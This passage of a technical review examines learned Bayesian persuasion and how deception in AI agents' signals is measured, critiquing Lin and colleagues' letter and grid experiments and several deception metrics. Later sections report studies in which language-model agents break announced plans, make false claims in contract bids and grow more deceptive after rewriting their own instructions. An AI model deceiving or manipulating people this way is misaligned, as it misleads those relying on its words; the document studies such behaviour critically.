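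These receivers know nothing about their own payoffs either, and in the model they follow every recommendation. Bacchiocchi and colleagues justify this by pointing out that the average loss from following goes to zero. That does little for a receiver who appears once, early on, and bears the loss without sharing in the later improvement. If early receivers refused to take part, the sender would not get the data it needs.

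Several later papers drop the assumption that receivers obey. In *Online Bayesian Persuasion Without a Clue* (2024), the receiver always takes its best action, but the sender knows neither the prior nor the receiver's payoffs and has to work out how the receiver responds. *Learning to Design Information* (Li and Tao Lin, 2025) considers a long-lived receiver whose belief about the state may be wrong and is unknown to the sender. Its example is a platform that charges users for a language model's output and decides what to tell them about a request's chance of success.

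The sender can learn what the receiver believes by watching how it acts. If a professor announces that he recommends every strong student and half of the weak ones, a recruiter who hires on his recommendation must believe that at least a third of students are strong. The professor can narrow the range by changing the fraction and watching again. But the recruiter might refuse on purpose to make the professor think that stronger evidence is needed. To discourage this, Li and Lin have the sender wait before using what it has learned. If the receiver discounts the future by 10 percent per period, a benefit that arrives 50 periods later is worth about half a percent of what it would be worth now, which is too little to make up for what the receiver loses by bluffing. The sender's regret grows only like $\log^2 T$.

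The 2026 papers extend this work in different directions while keeping fairly simple receivers:

- *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (2026) gives the receiver its own information about the state, of a quality that the sender doesn't know. The receiver combines this correctly with the sender's signal.
- *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026) has the sender probe a receiver with an unknown bias until it knows how strong a signal has to be.
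- *Meta-Learning for Repeated Bayesian Persuasion* (2026) lets the sender carry over what it learned from one Markov persuasion process to similar ones, with short-sighted receivers and a public scheme.

| Work | What the receiver is like | Does the sender commit? |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | New at each step, short-sighted, knows the prior and its payoffs | Yes |
| Bernasconi and colleagues | The same throughout, far-sighted, assumed to follow advice | Yes |
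| Bacchiocchi and colleagues | New at each step, short-sighted, knows nothing, assumed to follow advice | Yes |
| Li and Lin | The same throughout, strategic but impatient, with a fixed private belief | Yes |
| Lin and Chen | The same throughout, learns with a guaranteed limit on its regret | No |
| Lin and colleagues | The same throughout training, learns by policy gradient with no such limit | No announcement, but a penalty in training |

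Lin and Chen's setting is the closest to the 2023 method, but their guarantee doesn't cover it. The guarantee requires a receiver whose regret stays low whatever the sender does. A neural network trained by policy gradient may not meet this condition, particularly while the sender's scheme keeps changing.

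## The 2023 experiments: the sender's gain and the sum of payoffs

Lin and colleagues tested their method on the recommendation letter and on a small grid world called Reaching Goals. They judged it mainly by the sender's reward. To support their claim about social welfare, they also plotted the sum of the sender's and receiver's rewards, but they did not name a baseline for that sum.

The 2023 experiments compared five ways of training the sender. Four used either the ordinary policy gradient or the signalling gradient, each with or without the penalty for violating the extended obedience constraints. The fifth was DIAL, the method for cooperative agents. In DIAL, the sender learns only from feedback that the receiver produces while learning to estimate its own future reward, so if the agents' interests conflict, the sender is trained to serve the receiver. Each curve covers at least 15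 runs with different random seeds, including the runs that failed.

### The letter

Without the penalty, training with either gradient ended in silence, and the recruiter hired nobody. Training with DIAL ended in honest letters. With the penalty, both gradients produced schemes close to the professor's best one. The table lists the expected payoffs for these outcomes.

| Training method | Outcome | Professor | Recruiter | Sum |
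|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either gradient, no penalty | Silence | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DIAL | Honesty | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Either gradient, with penalty | Professor's best | just under 2/3 | just over 0 | 2/3 |

So a professor trained only on his own reward lowered welfare relative to honesty. He and the recruiter ended up with nothing, when honest letters would have given them a total of 2/3. The total reached 2/3 only when the designer added the penalty to the professor's objective.

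The last two rows tie because hiring a weak student adds nothing to the total under these payoffs. Only a third of students are strong, so no method can average a total above 2/3. The experiment could therefore show a selfish sender producing a lower total than an honest one, as it did without the penalty, but it could not show a higher one.

Yue Lin, the first author, also posted logs of individual training runs under the name Yuelin301. In these runs, the outcome seems to depend a lot on the weight of the penalty and on chance. In *recom_new_lam=6.25_eps=0.0* (Yuelin301, 2023), the weight is 6.25. The numbers in the log have no labels, but they fit a professor who recommends every strong student and 16 percent of the weak ones, and a recruiter that nearly always follows the letters. With those probabilities, the professor would average 0.44 and the recruiter 0.23, which is closer to the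 payoffs from honesty than to those from the professor's best scheme. The final rewards in the log are 0.46 and 0.30. They add up to 0.76, more than any scheme can average, so the last batch probably had more strong students than usual.

A heavy penalty may make the professor more honest than he needs to be because training estimates the constraint from a limited sample. An unlucky sample can make an acceptable scheme look like a violation, and the penalty then pushes him further below the limit of one half.

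In another run, *recom_new_lam=3.75_eps=0.0* (Yuelin301, 2023), the recruiter apparently ended up ignoring the letters even with the penalty. The results are consistent with a professor who recommends 79 percent of weak students and a recruiter who hires after fewer than 1 in 200 letters of either kind. By that point the penalty could have very little effect, because it shrinks as the recruiter stops distinguishing between the letters. The weight of 3.75 was within the range that Lin and colleagues give for the best value, which is somewhere between 0 and 5.

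Failures like this make an average curve harder to interpret. If 12 of 15 runs gave the professor 2/3 and the other three gave him nothing, his average would be 0.53. He would also average 0.53 if every run ended with him recommending 30 percent of weak students. But the sum of payoffs would average 0.53 in the first case and 0.67 in the second.

### Two apples on a grid

Reaching Goals is the two-pirates problem on a 3×3 or 5×5 grid, with apples in place of islands. The sender gets a reward when the receiver reaches the red apple, and the receiver gets an equal reward when it reaches the green one. The receiver moves one square at a time and, in the main experiments, sees its own position but neither apple. When the receiver collects an apple, a new one of the same colour appears on another square at random.

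After every step, each agent also receives a penalty based on the distance between the receiver and that agent's apple. An episode lasts 50 steps. On the smaller map an apple is worth 20 and the distance penalty has a multiplier of 5. On the larger map these numbers are 12 and 3.5.

The sender's message marks one square on the map, so there are 9 possible messages on the smaller map and 25 on the larger one, although the receiver has only four possible moves. The mark has no fixed meaning, so the sender could learn to point at the red apple, the green one or neither.

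Lin and colleagues expect more conflict on larger maps, because the two apples are less likely to be in the same place. A new apple lands on the other about one time in 8 on the 3×3 map and one time in 24 on the 5×5 map. The sender's information also matters more on a larger map. An apple is on average 2 steps from a random square on the 3×3 map and about 3.3 steps on the 5×5, so a receiver that always knew where its apple was could collect about 25 apples per episode on the smaller map and 15 on the larger.

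Even if the sender stayed silent, the receiver could follow a fixed loop, since it knows its own position. On either map, a loop can pass through every square but one. A new apple on the loop would be an average of 4 steps ahead on the smaller map and 12 on the larger. So a competent receiver would collect a fair number of both kinds of apple.

With a discount factor of 0.1, the agents may not have planned for apples very far ahead. If an apple is three steps away, its reward arrives two steps after the first move's reward and counts for a hundredth as much. The distance penalties change at every step, so the agents probably learned where to go largely from them.

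### A higher total, but compared with what?

Lin writes in the blog post that the constraints made the big difference in the letter experiment, while the signalling gradient did in Reaching Goals. Three logs from the 5×5 map give an idea of the size of the effect. *RG_map5_SGOC* (Yuelin301, 2023) records a run with the signalling gradient and the penalty, *RG_map5_PGOC* (Yuelin301, 2023) a run with the ordinary gradient and the penalty, and *RG_map5_DIAL* (Yuelin301, 2023) a run with DIAL.

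Each log ends with three unlabelled numbers, and the third is the sum of the other two. The first is probably the receiver's reward and the second the sender's. That order fits the letter runs, where the professor (the sender) can never earn less than the recruiter (the receiver). It is unclear from the logs whether the published curves include these runs.

| Training method | Sender | Receiver | Sum |
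|---|---|---|---|
| Signalling gradient with penalty | 127.9 | −72.1 | 55.8 |
| Ordinary gradient with penalty | −137.9 | −154.1 | −292.0 |
| DIAL | −81.9 | −68.0 | −149.9 |

The ordinary gradient may have done badly because there are 25 possible messages and each update uses information only about the one the sender sent. The signalling gradient can also use the receiver's network to estimate how a different message would have changed the next move. This could speed up learning even if the ordinary gradient is unbiased.

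The selfish sender's sum is about 206 points higher than DIAL's, but this may not show that a selfish sender can raise welfare, because DIAL does not seem to have produced honest, useful signals in this run. The rules treat the two apples identically, so a receiver that always knew where the green apple was should earn at least as much as the sender earned in the first row, about 128. If the selfish sender was directing the receiver almost straight to the red apple, honesty would also give the sender about −72, and the sum would be the same as in the first row.

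The DIAL receiver earned only −68, and the sender earned about the same. Messages that told the receiver little about either apple would produce this pattern, because its route would then serve both agents about equally well. The 206-point gap therefore seems to be between a sender that learned to communicate and one that mostly did not. The receiver also did slightly worse with the selfish sender than with DIAL, so the whole gain went to the sender.

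A better test would include a silence baseline, in which the receiver learns the task without messages, and an honesty baseline, in which the sender always reveals the green apple. None of the five training methods is guaranteed to produce either condition.

### When the receiver can see more

Lin and colleagues also varied what the receiver could see on the 3×3 map: nothing, its own position, or both its position and the green apple. The sender earned less when the receiver could see more. This makes sense because a receiver that already knows where its apple is has little reason to follow the sender's directions.

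The last of these conditions is also a reasonable substitute for the missing honesty baseline, because a receiver that sees itself and the green apple knows everything it needs, just as it would with an honest sender. Judging by the names of two more logs, *RG_map3_SGOC_oj_00* (Yuelin301, 2023) probably records a run in which the receiver saw nothing, and *RG_map3_SGOC_oj_11* (Yuelin301, 2023) one in which it saw both.

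| What the receiver sees | Sender | Receiver | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 850.7 | 99.9 | 950.6 |
| Itself and the green apple | 121.5 | 908.3 | 1,029.8 |

The receiver that depended on the sender earned 89 percent less than the one that could see for itself, but the two agents' total payoff was only 8 percent lower. There was only one run of each kind, so the 8 percent difference could easily be chance. The sender's and receiver's rewards almost swapped, as expected from the symmetry of the task, because directing the receiver to red apples instead of green ones mostly moves payoff from one agent to the other.

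These totals can't come from the published reward scale, because 25 apples at 20 each would earn only 500 before penalties. Lin and colleagues' 2024 slides give other scales, including 30 per apple in one example and a penalty multiplier of 50 in the results. The two runs can be compared with each other, but not with the published curves.

Neither a selfish sender nor an honest one can be expected to produce the highest possible sum. Suppose the red apple is three squares to the right of the receiver and the green one is one square to the left. Collecting the green apple first adds two steps. On the 5×5 map, a well-directed receiver collects a red apple about every 3.3 steps, so the sender loses about 0.6 of an apple through the delay, while the receiver gains a whole one. If we ignore the distance penalties and the chance that the receiver would pass the green apple later anyway, the detour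 raises the sum by about 0.4 of an apple.

A selfish sender would recommend such a detour only if it needed to keep the receiver's trust. With an honest sender, the receiver would have no reason of its own to make a similar detour for a red apple. Training a sender on the sum of the rewards would show how much total reward each approach misses, but Lin and colleagues' comparison doesn't include such a sender.

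### Adding a constant to the sender's rewards

Lin and colleagues' argument about constants fails in Reaching Goals for the same reason as in the letter task. Every episode has 50 steps, so an extra 1 per step adds 50 to the sum whatever the receiver does. If episodes ended when the receiver reached an apple, a constant per step would reward the sender for delay and could change its behaviour, but episodes don't end this way in either task.

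Lin and colleagues are right that DIAL takes no account of the sender's reward, which matters when a bonus depends on the receiver's action. Suppose red apples on the 5×5 map become worth 24 while green ones stay at 12, so that fifteen red apples are worth 360 and fifteen green ones 180. A selfish sender directs the receiver to the red apples and a successful DIAL sender doesn't, so the selfish sender produces the higher sum. If the green apples had doubled in value instead, the DIAL sender would produce the higher sum, because the selfish sender would still direct the receiver to red apples. The selfish sender's effect on welfare therefore depends on which apples are worth more.

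### What the two tasks leave untested

The biggest gap is that neither experiment makes the receiver lose more than the sender gains, so the tasks omit the cases where persuasion would do the most damage compared with honesty. Repeating the letter experiment with a few different penalties for a weak hire would have been a quick way to test the welfare claim, since each of the two logged letter runs took less than four minutes, compared with 19 to 22 hours for the 5×5 runs.

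The receivers also had little opportunity to resist. Lin and colleagues had worried about strategic refusals to hire, but report that none occurred in their experiments. This is unsurprising, because each letter episode has only one step and the recruiter's learning rule does not account for how refusing now might change the professor's future letters. In Reaching Goals, the receiver has no memory within an episode and gives very little weight to later rewards. The lack of resistance is therefore weak evidence about how receivers that can plan further ahead would behave.

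Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the receiver is at a disadvantage, because a rational receiver will follow advice that makes it only slightly better off. They suggest that several receivers could evaluate a sender and refuse to cooperate with one with a bad reputation, which would force it to reveal more. They compare this to the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Their experiments had only one receiver at a time, so they couldn't test this idea.

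## How deception in learned signals is measured

The professor's two signals have no fixed meaning, so a signal can be judged false only by reference to how that professor uses it. When Lin and colleagues trained many pairs of agents on the letter task, signal 1 came to stand for strong students in some runs and weak students in others. Each recruiter could read the code of the professor it had trained with. Sending 1 for a weak student was therefore an undeserved recommendation only in the runs where 1 stood for strong students.

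An observer can check how the sender uses its signals, how the receiver responds and what each earns. These checks often give conflicting results, even for a single letter.

### A score for honesty

Lin and colleagues score the professor's honesty as

$$H=\big|\varphi(1\mid\text{strong})-\varphi(1\mid\text{weak})\big|.$$

Because of the absolute value, the score doesn't depend on which signal the professor uses for strong students. Honest letters score $|1-0|=1$. His best scheme, recommending every strong student and half of the weak ones, scores $|1-\tfrac12|=\tfrac12$. Silence scores 0 because he sends signal 1 equally often for both kinds of student.

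$H$ measures how much the signal varies with the student's quality, which is closer to informativeness than to honesty. A professor who stays silent scores 0, the lowest possible score, but misleads nobody, because the recruiter still believes, correctly, that one student in three is strong. A professor who has won the recruiter's trust and then recommends everyone also scores 0, although he gets every weak student hired.

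Scores in the middle are ambiguous too. A professor who recommends half of the strong students and none of the weak ones scores $\tfrac12$, the same as under the scheme that is best for him. But every student he recommends is strong, and he and the recruiter each earn 1/6, whereas under his best scheme he earns 2/3 and the recruiter earns nothing.

Lin and colleagues used the score to study a stricter version of their constraint, in which following the signals must benefit the receiver by at least some margin, or slack, $\delta$. If the recruiter follows the letters and the professor recommends every strong student, the condition for a recommendation becomes

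$$\tfrac13-\tfrac23y\ \ge\ \delta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad y\le\tfrac12-\tfrac32\delta\quad\text{and}\quad H\ge\tfrac12+\tfrac32\delta.$$

In the experiments, honesty rose with both the slack and the weight of the penalty until the slack reached about 0.15 and the weight about 3.75, where Lin and colleagues describe the sender as "very honest". The formula requires a score of only 0.725 at that slack, and full honesty only at a slack of 1/3. The penalty may have made the professor more honest than the constraint required, as it seems to have done in the logged run with a weight of 6.25 and no slack, where his letters would score about 0.84.

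The published formula applies the slack to the total over all pairs of signals. That total is already 1/3 under the professor's best scheme, so a slack of 0.15 should have changed nothing. The training code may instead have applied the slack to each pair separately.

A higher score doesn't raise welfare in the original letter game, because hiring a weak student adds nothing to the combined payoff. If the professor recommends every strong student and the recruiter follows his advice, each increase of 0.1 in $H$ moves a payoff of about 0.067 per student from the professor to the recruiter.

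### What the recruiter believes

Lin and colleagues write that a self-interested sender aims to "confuse" the receiver and that senders typically learn deceptive strategies. But in their analysis of the recommendation letter, it is hard to say what the recruiter is confused about. If the professor recommends weak students with probability $\tfrac12-\varepsilon$, a recommended student is strong with probability $1/(2-2\varepsilon)$, and a recruiter who knows the scheme believes exactly this probability. It is 50.5 percent at $\varepsilon=0.01$ and approaches one half as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

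The professor certainly withholds information. He knows which of the recommended students are weak, and the recruiter can't tell.

He also misleads the recruiter about particular students. When he recommends a weak one, the recruiter's belief that the student is strong rises from 1/3 to 1/2, away from the truth, and it makes a hire it would otherwise have refused. This happens with one student in three. A medical test with false positives also misleads doctors about some healthy patients, and few people would call its results lies, but nobody chose the test's error rate to increase hospital admissions.

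His letters make the recruiter's beliefs more accurate overall, reducing the average squared error of its estimate from 2/9 to 1/6, and they don't give it false beliefs on average.

The recruiter's beliefs can be wrong on average only if it is wrong about how the professor chooses whom to recommend. For example, if the professor starts recommending everyone while the recruiter still expects his best scheme, the recruiter will believe that half of the recommended students are strong when only a third are.

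| Letters | Honesty score | Recruiter's belief that a recommended student is strong | Share who are strong | Recruiter's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same letter for everyone, and the recruiter knows it | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Professor's best scheme | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Honest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| A recommendation for everyone, and the recruiter expects the best scheme | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 | −1/3 |

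The difference between misleading the recruiter about one student and misleading it on average matters for welfare. The guarantee that persuasion never lowers the sum of payoffs below the silence baseline depends partly on the receiver having correct beliefs. It holds however much the professor withholds, and however many undeserved recommendations the professor makes, as long as the recruiter has allowed for them. In the last row, the recruiter loses 1/3 per student because of its false belief. The professor's gain of 1 still keeps the sum above the baseline, but the sum would be negative if the recruiter lost 4 instead of 1 on each weak hire. The honesty score doesn't distinguish this row from the first.

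Researchers can use the receiver's actions as a proxy for its beliefs, since a neural network has no labelled estimate of how likely a student is to be strong. They can freeze both agents, record what happens after each signal, and calculate how much more the receiver would have earned from its best response to that signal. In the table, this difference is zero for the first three rows and 1/3 per student for the last. A positive difference doesn't prove that the sender caused the mistake, since a badly trained receiver can misread honest letters.

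### Messages that nobody uses

The honesty score also ignores whether messages affect the receiver. A professor who writes perfectly honest letters to a recruiter that rejects everyone scores 1. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) measures signalling and listening separately. An agent shows "positive signalling" if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does, and "positive listening" if some message from another agent changes its behaviour.

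Mutual information, a standard measure of dependence, is the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Unlike $H$, it works for any number of signals, including the 25 squares a sender can mark in the larger apple-collecting task. Honest letters carry about 0.92 bits about each student, the professor's best scheme carries 0.25 bits, and silence carries none.

Lowe and colleagues showed that an agent's messages can carry information about its actions while having little effect on the listener. They trained pairs of agents on games in which each agent chooses one of two, four or eight actions, and a table gives both agents' payoffs for every combination of actions. Both agents saw the payoffs and exchanged messages before acting. When the payoffs stayed the same from round to round, the agents didn't learn to communicate. When the researchers drew new payoffs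 at random each round, the messages started to carry information about the sender's next action, and one agent seemed to be announcing its plans.

The researchers then replaced every message with a random one before the other agent saw it. The messages that agents sent remained just as informative about their own next actions, as measured by the mutual information in the table.

| Training | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
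|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Random messages delivered | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| No training of the message output | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

This happened because each agent chose its message and its action from the same internal layers, which had learned to sort situations by the best action. Even an untrained message output reflected some of that sorting. When Lowe and colleagues used a separate network for messages, most of the apparent signalling disappeared.

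One test of listening changes the message in a fixed situation and measures how much the other agent's action probabilities change. They hardly changed in 89 percent of the two-action games, 98 percent of the four-action games and 99.9 percent of the eight-action games. The agents had little reason to listen, because they could use the payoffs to predict each other's actions about as well without the messages.

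Switching off a channel after training is a poor substitute for this test. Lowe and colleagues point out that a network may fail because an empty message is unfamiliar, even if the messages never contained anything useful.

The paper's influence measure fails to detect the influence of a sender who always sends the same message in a given situation. As published, the algorithm weights each alternative message by the probability that the sender would have sent it in that situation. For example, an honest professor always writes the same letter about a strong student, so the other letter gets no weight and the professor's calculated influence is zero, even though the letter decides whether the student gets the job. Weighting the messages equally would fix this.

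A simpler measure is the mutual information between the letter and the recruiter's decision. Lowe and colleagues warn that such a measure can fail to detect that a receiver is using a message when its best response also depends on other things it sees, but this recruiter sees only the letter. If the recruiter follows the advice, the mutual information is 0.92 bits for both honest letters and the professor's best scheme. The values are equal because the professor recommends one third of students in the first case and two thirds in the second, and these splits are equally hard to predict. Deception requires influence, but the amount of influence doesn't show whether the sender is using it honestly.

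### Who gains from the exchange

Noukhovitch and colleagues take their payoff test from research on animal signals. Under this test, an exchange counts as manipulation instead of communication if it leaves one agent worse off than silence would. They argue that measuring influence or total reward is not enough to distinguish the two when interests conflict.

Choosing training settings by total reward can also favour lopsided results. In the circle game used by Noukhovitch and colleagues, the sender's and receiver's targets lie a fixed angle apart. If the angle is 120° and the receiver picks its own target, it loses 0° and the sender loses 120°. If it picks the point halfway between the targets, each loses 60°. The losses sum to 120° in both cases, but the squared losses sum to 14,400 in the first and 7,200 in the second. Noukhovitch and colleagues recommend choosing settings by the squared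 losses, but warn that the chosen settings may still produce manipulation.

The payoff test classifies a professor who recommends everyone to a trusting recruiter as deceptive, because this lowers the recruiter's payoff by 1/3 compared with silence. A professor who stays just inside the recruiter's limit passes the test, because both agents then gain at least a little over silence. The test doesn't count the 1/3 that the recruiter would have gained from honest letters.

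Manipulation in this sense doesn't require a false belief. The senders that lost out in the circle game had seen their targets directly and weren't wrong about them. An honest sender can also lose out, as in the safe-action game, where it earns 1 by telling the truth and would earn 3 by staying silent. The test is useful for identifying who was harmed relative to silence, but "manipulation" is a misleading name for some of these cases.

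### Definitions of deception

*AI Deception* (2025), a survey by Chen, Fang and colleagues, compares four ways of defining deception. The letter fits some of them much better than others.

Under the semantic definition, an agent deceives by asserting something false. Whether the professor does so depends on how we translate signal 1. If it means "this student is strong", half of his recommendations are false. If it means "this student is at least as likely to be strong as weak, given how I make recommendations", they are all true. If it means "hire this student", it is advice, which is neither true nor false.

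**Intention.** Philosophers often define deception as a deliberate attempt to make someone believe something false. To get a student hired, the professor needs the recruiter to believe only that the student has an even chance of being strong. Under his best scheme, that estimate is correct given what the recruiter knows, so he exploits the recruiter's uncertainty without needing it to believe anything false. When he recommends everyone, he needs the recruiter to believe falsely that his recommendations are still selective.

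Intention is also hard to establish in a trained network. According to the survey, some researchers use a language model's written reasoning as evidence of its intentions, but it is uncertain whether such text reflects real intentions. A sender that outputs only a 0 or a 1 produces no written reasoning to examine.

Game-theoretic definitions treat deception as a rational way of influencing an opponent's beliefs when one side knows more. The professor's best scheme counts as deception on this view. The survey criticises this approach for assuming full rationality and overlooking misleading behaviour that arises by accident in training.

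The survey's preferred definition of deception is functional and doesn't refer to intention. A signal is deceptive if the receiver's action actually or potentially benefits the sender, the action is rational given what the receiver believes, and that belief differs from the sender's own. A professor's recommendation for a weak student meets all three conditions: the professor benefits from the hire, hiring is rational for an employer who believes the student has an even chance of being strong, and the professor knows the student is weak.

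A recommendation for a strong student also seems to meet the conditions for deception. The professor is certain that the student is strong, while the recruiter thinks there is only an even chance of that. The survey explicitly does not require the receiver's belief to be false. So if any difference in belief is enough, the professor deceives the recruiter even when he recommends a student who deserves the job.

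Elsewhere, the survey describes the test for deception as whether a signal systematically causes false beliefs. This test excludes recommendations for strong students, but also Bayesian persuasion, where the receiver knows the scheme and updates correctly. Yet the survey gives Bayesian persuasion as an example of how an agent can deceive systematically. The disagreement is about whether to compare the receiver's belief with everything the sender knows or with the evidence the signal actually provides. The second comparison seems better for learned signals, because the first would make almost any incomplete disclosure deceptive if it helped the sender.

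The survey's advice on separating deception from error is more useful in practice. It is to look for false signals that become more common when they benefit the sender, recur in similar situations, and change the receiver's behaviour when an experimenter intervenes. In the letter game, an experimenter could train one professor who earns 1 for every hire and another who shares the recruiter's payoffs. If only the first recommends weak students, his reward explains the difference, without any guesswork about his intentions. Doubling his reward might not make him recommend more of them, though, because the recruiter's tolerance sets the limit.

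### Language-model agents in games

Agents that talk in ordinary language start with a shared vocabulary, so researchers can compare what an agent said with what it did or knew. Three studies from 2026 scored deception this way, but their methods differ too much for their percentages to be comparable.

In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) had 20 copies of the model gpt-5-mini play a game of industry, arms and raids on neighbours, in which all of them drew on a shared environment. Agents could announce whom they would attack next turn. The researchers compared about 18,700 announcements with what the agents then did to find broken ones.

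When the instructions did not mention lying, 44 percent of announcements turned out to be false, compared with 65 percent when the instructions allowed it. Most false announcements either threatened an attack that never came or named a different neighbour from the one the agent attacked. The share of announcements that named the wrong target doubled from 17 to 34 percent when lying was allowed. Promises of peace followed by an attack made up only 0.4 to 2 percent.

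Any mismatch between an agent's announced plan and its action counted as a lie, so these rates are probably too high. Agents announced their plans one turn before acting, and an agent might have changed its plan after seeing its neighbours' new strength. Asking each agent privately for its plan when it makes its announcement would help separate lies from changes of plan.

The study's results also loosely parallel Lin and colleagues' welfare claim. When agents had no record of who had kept their word, permission to lie raised the share that survived from 26 to 40 percent and the share of the environment left at the end from 40 to 46 percent. But survival doesn't measure total payoff, and the comparison group wasn't honest, since nearly half of its announcements were also false.

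**False claims in bids.** In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had language models compete for contracts in 50 business scenarios. Each bidder had a private profile of its real abilities, costs and timelines. GPT-4o played the client and chose a winner from the public bids alone. It also audited the bids by comparing them with the profiles, and the researchers report that its judgements agreed closely with those of human annotators.

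Three scores measure deception by bidders. The deception rate is the share of sessions in which a bidder makes at least one false claim, the intensity is the average number of false claims per session, and the density is the share of turns that contain a false claim. Six leading models from 2025 made single bids with no instructions about deception. Their deception rates ranged from 0.84 to 0.94, and their intensities from 3.0 to 3.6 false claims per session.

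The models then reviewed a session and rewrote their own instructions once. The table shows the results for GPT-5, which still had no instructions about deception.

| GPT-5 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts won | 6% | 48% |
| Deception rate | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Deceptive claims per session | 3.46 | 3.92 |
| Deception density | 0.64 | 0.78 |

Ying and colleagues conclude that agents learn to win by getting better at lying. Lying became somewhat more common, but GPT-5 won eight times as many contracts with only 13 percent more false claims, so it may just have learned to write better bids. The density score is also far lower than the deception rate, although by the stated definitions the two should be equal, because each bidder had only one turn in these sessions.

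Density and intensity can move in opposite directions. Some agents received guidance to favour truthful strategies when they rewrote their instructions. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi-K2, density was lower with this guidance, at about 0.40, but intensity was higher, at 5.3 to 5.4 compared with about 3.7. Ying and colleagues interpret the higher intensity as the extra rhetorical effort needed to be honest. But they define intensity as a count of deceptive claims, so the guided agents made more of them.

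In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 text-based games of *Among Us*, in which hidden impostors try to kill their crewmates without getting voted out. Llama 3.2 played every role. A Gemini model classified 91.2 percent of the deceptive statements as vague or noncommittal, 2.2 percent as outright falsehoods and 0.7 percent as concealing a relevant fact. The remaining 6 percent or so were missing or impossible to classify.

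On a sample of 50 statements, Gemini agreed with human coders 86 percent of the time, while the two human coders agreed with each other 73 percent of the time. Gemini also gave 87 percent of statements the same label in all three runs over the whole dataset. That is decent reliability for a difficult judgement. The categories are a bigger problem, because the published list has none for an honest statement and the results cover crewmates as well as impostors. An innocent player who says "I didn't really see what happened" could therefore count as evasive. The percentages for each label don't establish how often the agents deceived anyone.

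Vague statements were more common in games where players voted out more of the others, with a correlation of about 0.57. Milkowski and Weninger interpret this as a response to suspicion. But votes take place at meetings, where every surviving player speaks, so games with more votes would contain more statements of most kinds. Milkowski and Weninger found no reliable link between any type of deception and winning.

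### What public words settle

Some lies are easy to identify when agents use ordinary words, because researchers don't have to work out a private code first. They can check a bidder's claim to have a skill against its profile, or an impostor's claim to have been in a certain room against the game log. They could not check the professor's signal 1 this way without evidence of how he had used it before.

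Much of what agents say is harder to check. In the *Among Us* games, 98 percent of statements were directives, such as suggestions about where to look next. Like "hire this student", directives don't assert anything, so a search for falsehoods will find few even if the advice is designed to mislead.

False statements don't always produce false beliefs, either. If every bidder claims twice its real capacity and the client halves every claim, the client's estimates are right. Like a recruiter who knows that half of the recommended students are weak, the client isn't misled. A true but selective statement can do more harm to a listener who takes it at face value.

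The scores in these three studies are based on what agents said and did, not on what their listeners came to believe. In the bidding game, the researchers could correct the false claims, rerun the client's decision and see whether the winner changed. This would show which lies affected the outcome, and would apply Lowe and colleagues' method of changing a message to a case where the true message is known.

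## Conflict of interest, the receiver's own sight and payment for information

In the letter game, the degree of conflict is fixed, and the recruiter learns about a student only from the letter. In *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives*, Sreenivas and Larson vary both the conflict and how much the receiver can see for itself. They also let the sender charge for its advice, so it can profit from honesty.

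### The least honesty a receiver will accept

At the start of each episode, the sender commits to a probability $p$. At every step, it recommends the action that is best for the receiver with probability $p$, and otherwise the action that is best for itself. Sreenivas and Larson assume that the sender can already compute both actions, so it only has to learn how honest to be.

Let $V_{\text{hon}}$ be the receiver's payoff from following fully honest advice, $V_{\text{self}}$ its payoff from following fully selfish advice, and $V_0$ what it earns alone. It accepts the advice if

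$$p\,V_{\text{hon}}+(1-p)\,V_{\text{self}}\ \ge\ V_0,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p\ \ge\ p_{\min}=\frac{V_0-V_{\text{self}}}{V_{\text{hon}}-V_{\text{self}}}.$$

The sender's own payoff falls as $p$ rises, so it chooses $p_{\min}$, or 0 if the formula gives a negative number. In the letter game, the recruiter gets 1/3 from honest advice, −1/3 from hiring everyone and 0 without letters, so $p_{\min}=\tfrac12$. Honest and selfish advice both recommend hiring strong students, so this is again the professor's best scheme. A recruiter that could earn 1/6 without letters would follow the advice only if $p$ were at least $\tfrac34$.

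The formula is less reliable in longer tasks, because payoffs may not be linear in $p$. Suppose an apple lies five squares to the left and a diamond five squares to the right, and the sender recommends each direction half the time. The receiver moves back and forth, taking 25 steps on average to reach either one instead of five. The formula also compares following all the advice with following none of it, but a receiver with some sight of its own may do better than either by following advice only when it has no other information.

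Sreenivas and Larson first tested learning on the recommendation letter example. The professor chose among schemes with a bandit algorithm that tracked each scheme's recent payoff, and kept each choice for 50 letters. The recruiter saw both the scheme and the letter. Over 200,000 letters, averaged across 100 trials, the professor earned 0.54 per student and the recruiter 0.06. The professor mostly recommended every strong student and 45 percent of weak ones, or used the reverse scheme, in which the absence of a recommendation was the good sign.

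Either scheme, if followed exactly, would give payoffs of 0.63 and 0.03. The observed sum of 0.60 is a little below the 2/3 that honesty would give. Since weak hires add nothing to the sum, the recruiter must have hired about 90 percent of the strong students, and probably missed the rest because of experimentation.

When the professor could choose from a finer set of 153 schemes, his average fell to 0.45. Sreenivas and Larson report that when he recommended every strong student, he mostly recommended between 52 and 62 percent of weak ones, which they call consistent with theory. But the recruiter's limit is 50 percent, so they probably swapped these figures with those for the mirror-image code.

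### Apples, diamonds and an angle

The larger experiment uses a 10×10 grid with one apple and one diamond, each of which reappears elsewhere once the receiver collects it. The receiver gets 1 for an apple and nothing for a diamond. The sender gets $\cos\theta$ for an apple and $\sin\theta$ for a diamond. At $\theta=0°$ the two agents have identical rewards, at 90° the sender is rewarded only for diamonds, and at 180° it loses 1 whenever the receiver gains 1.

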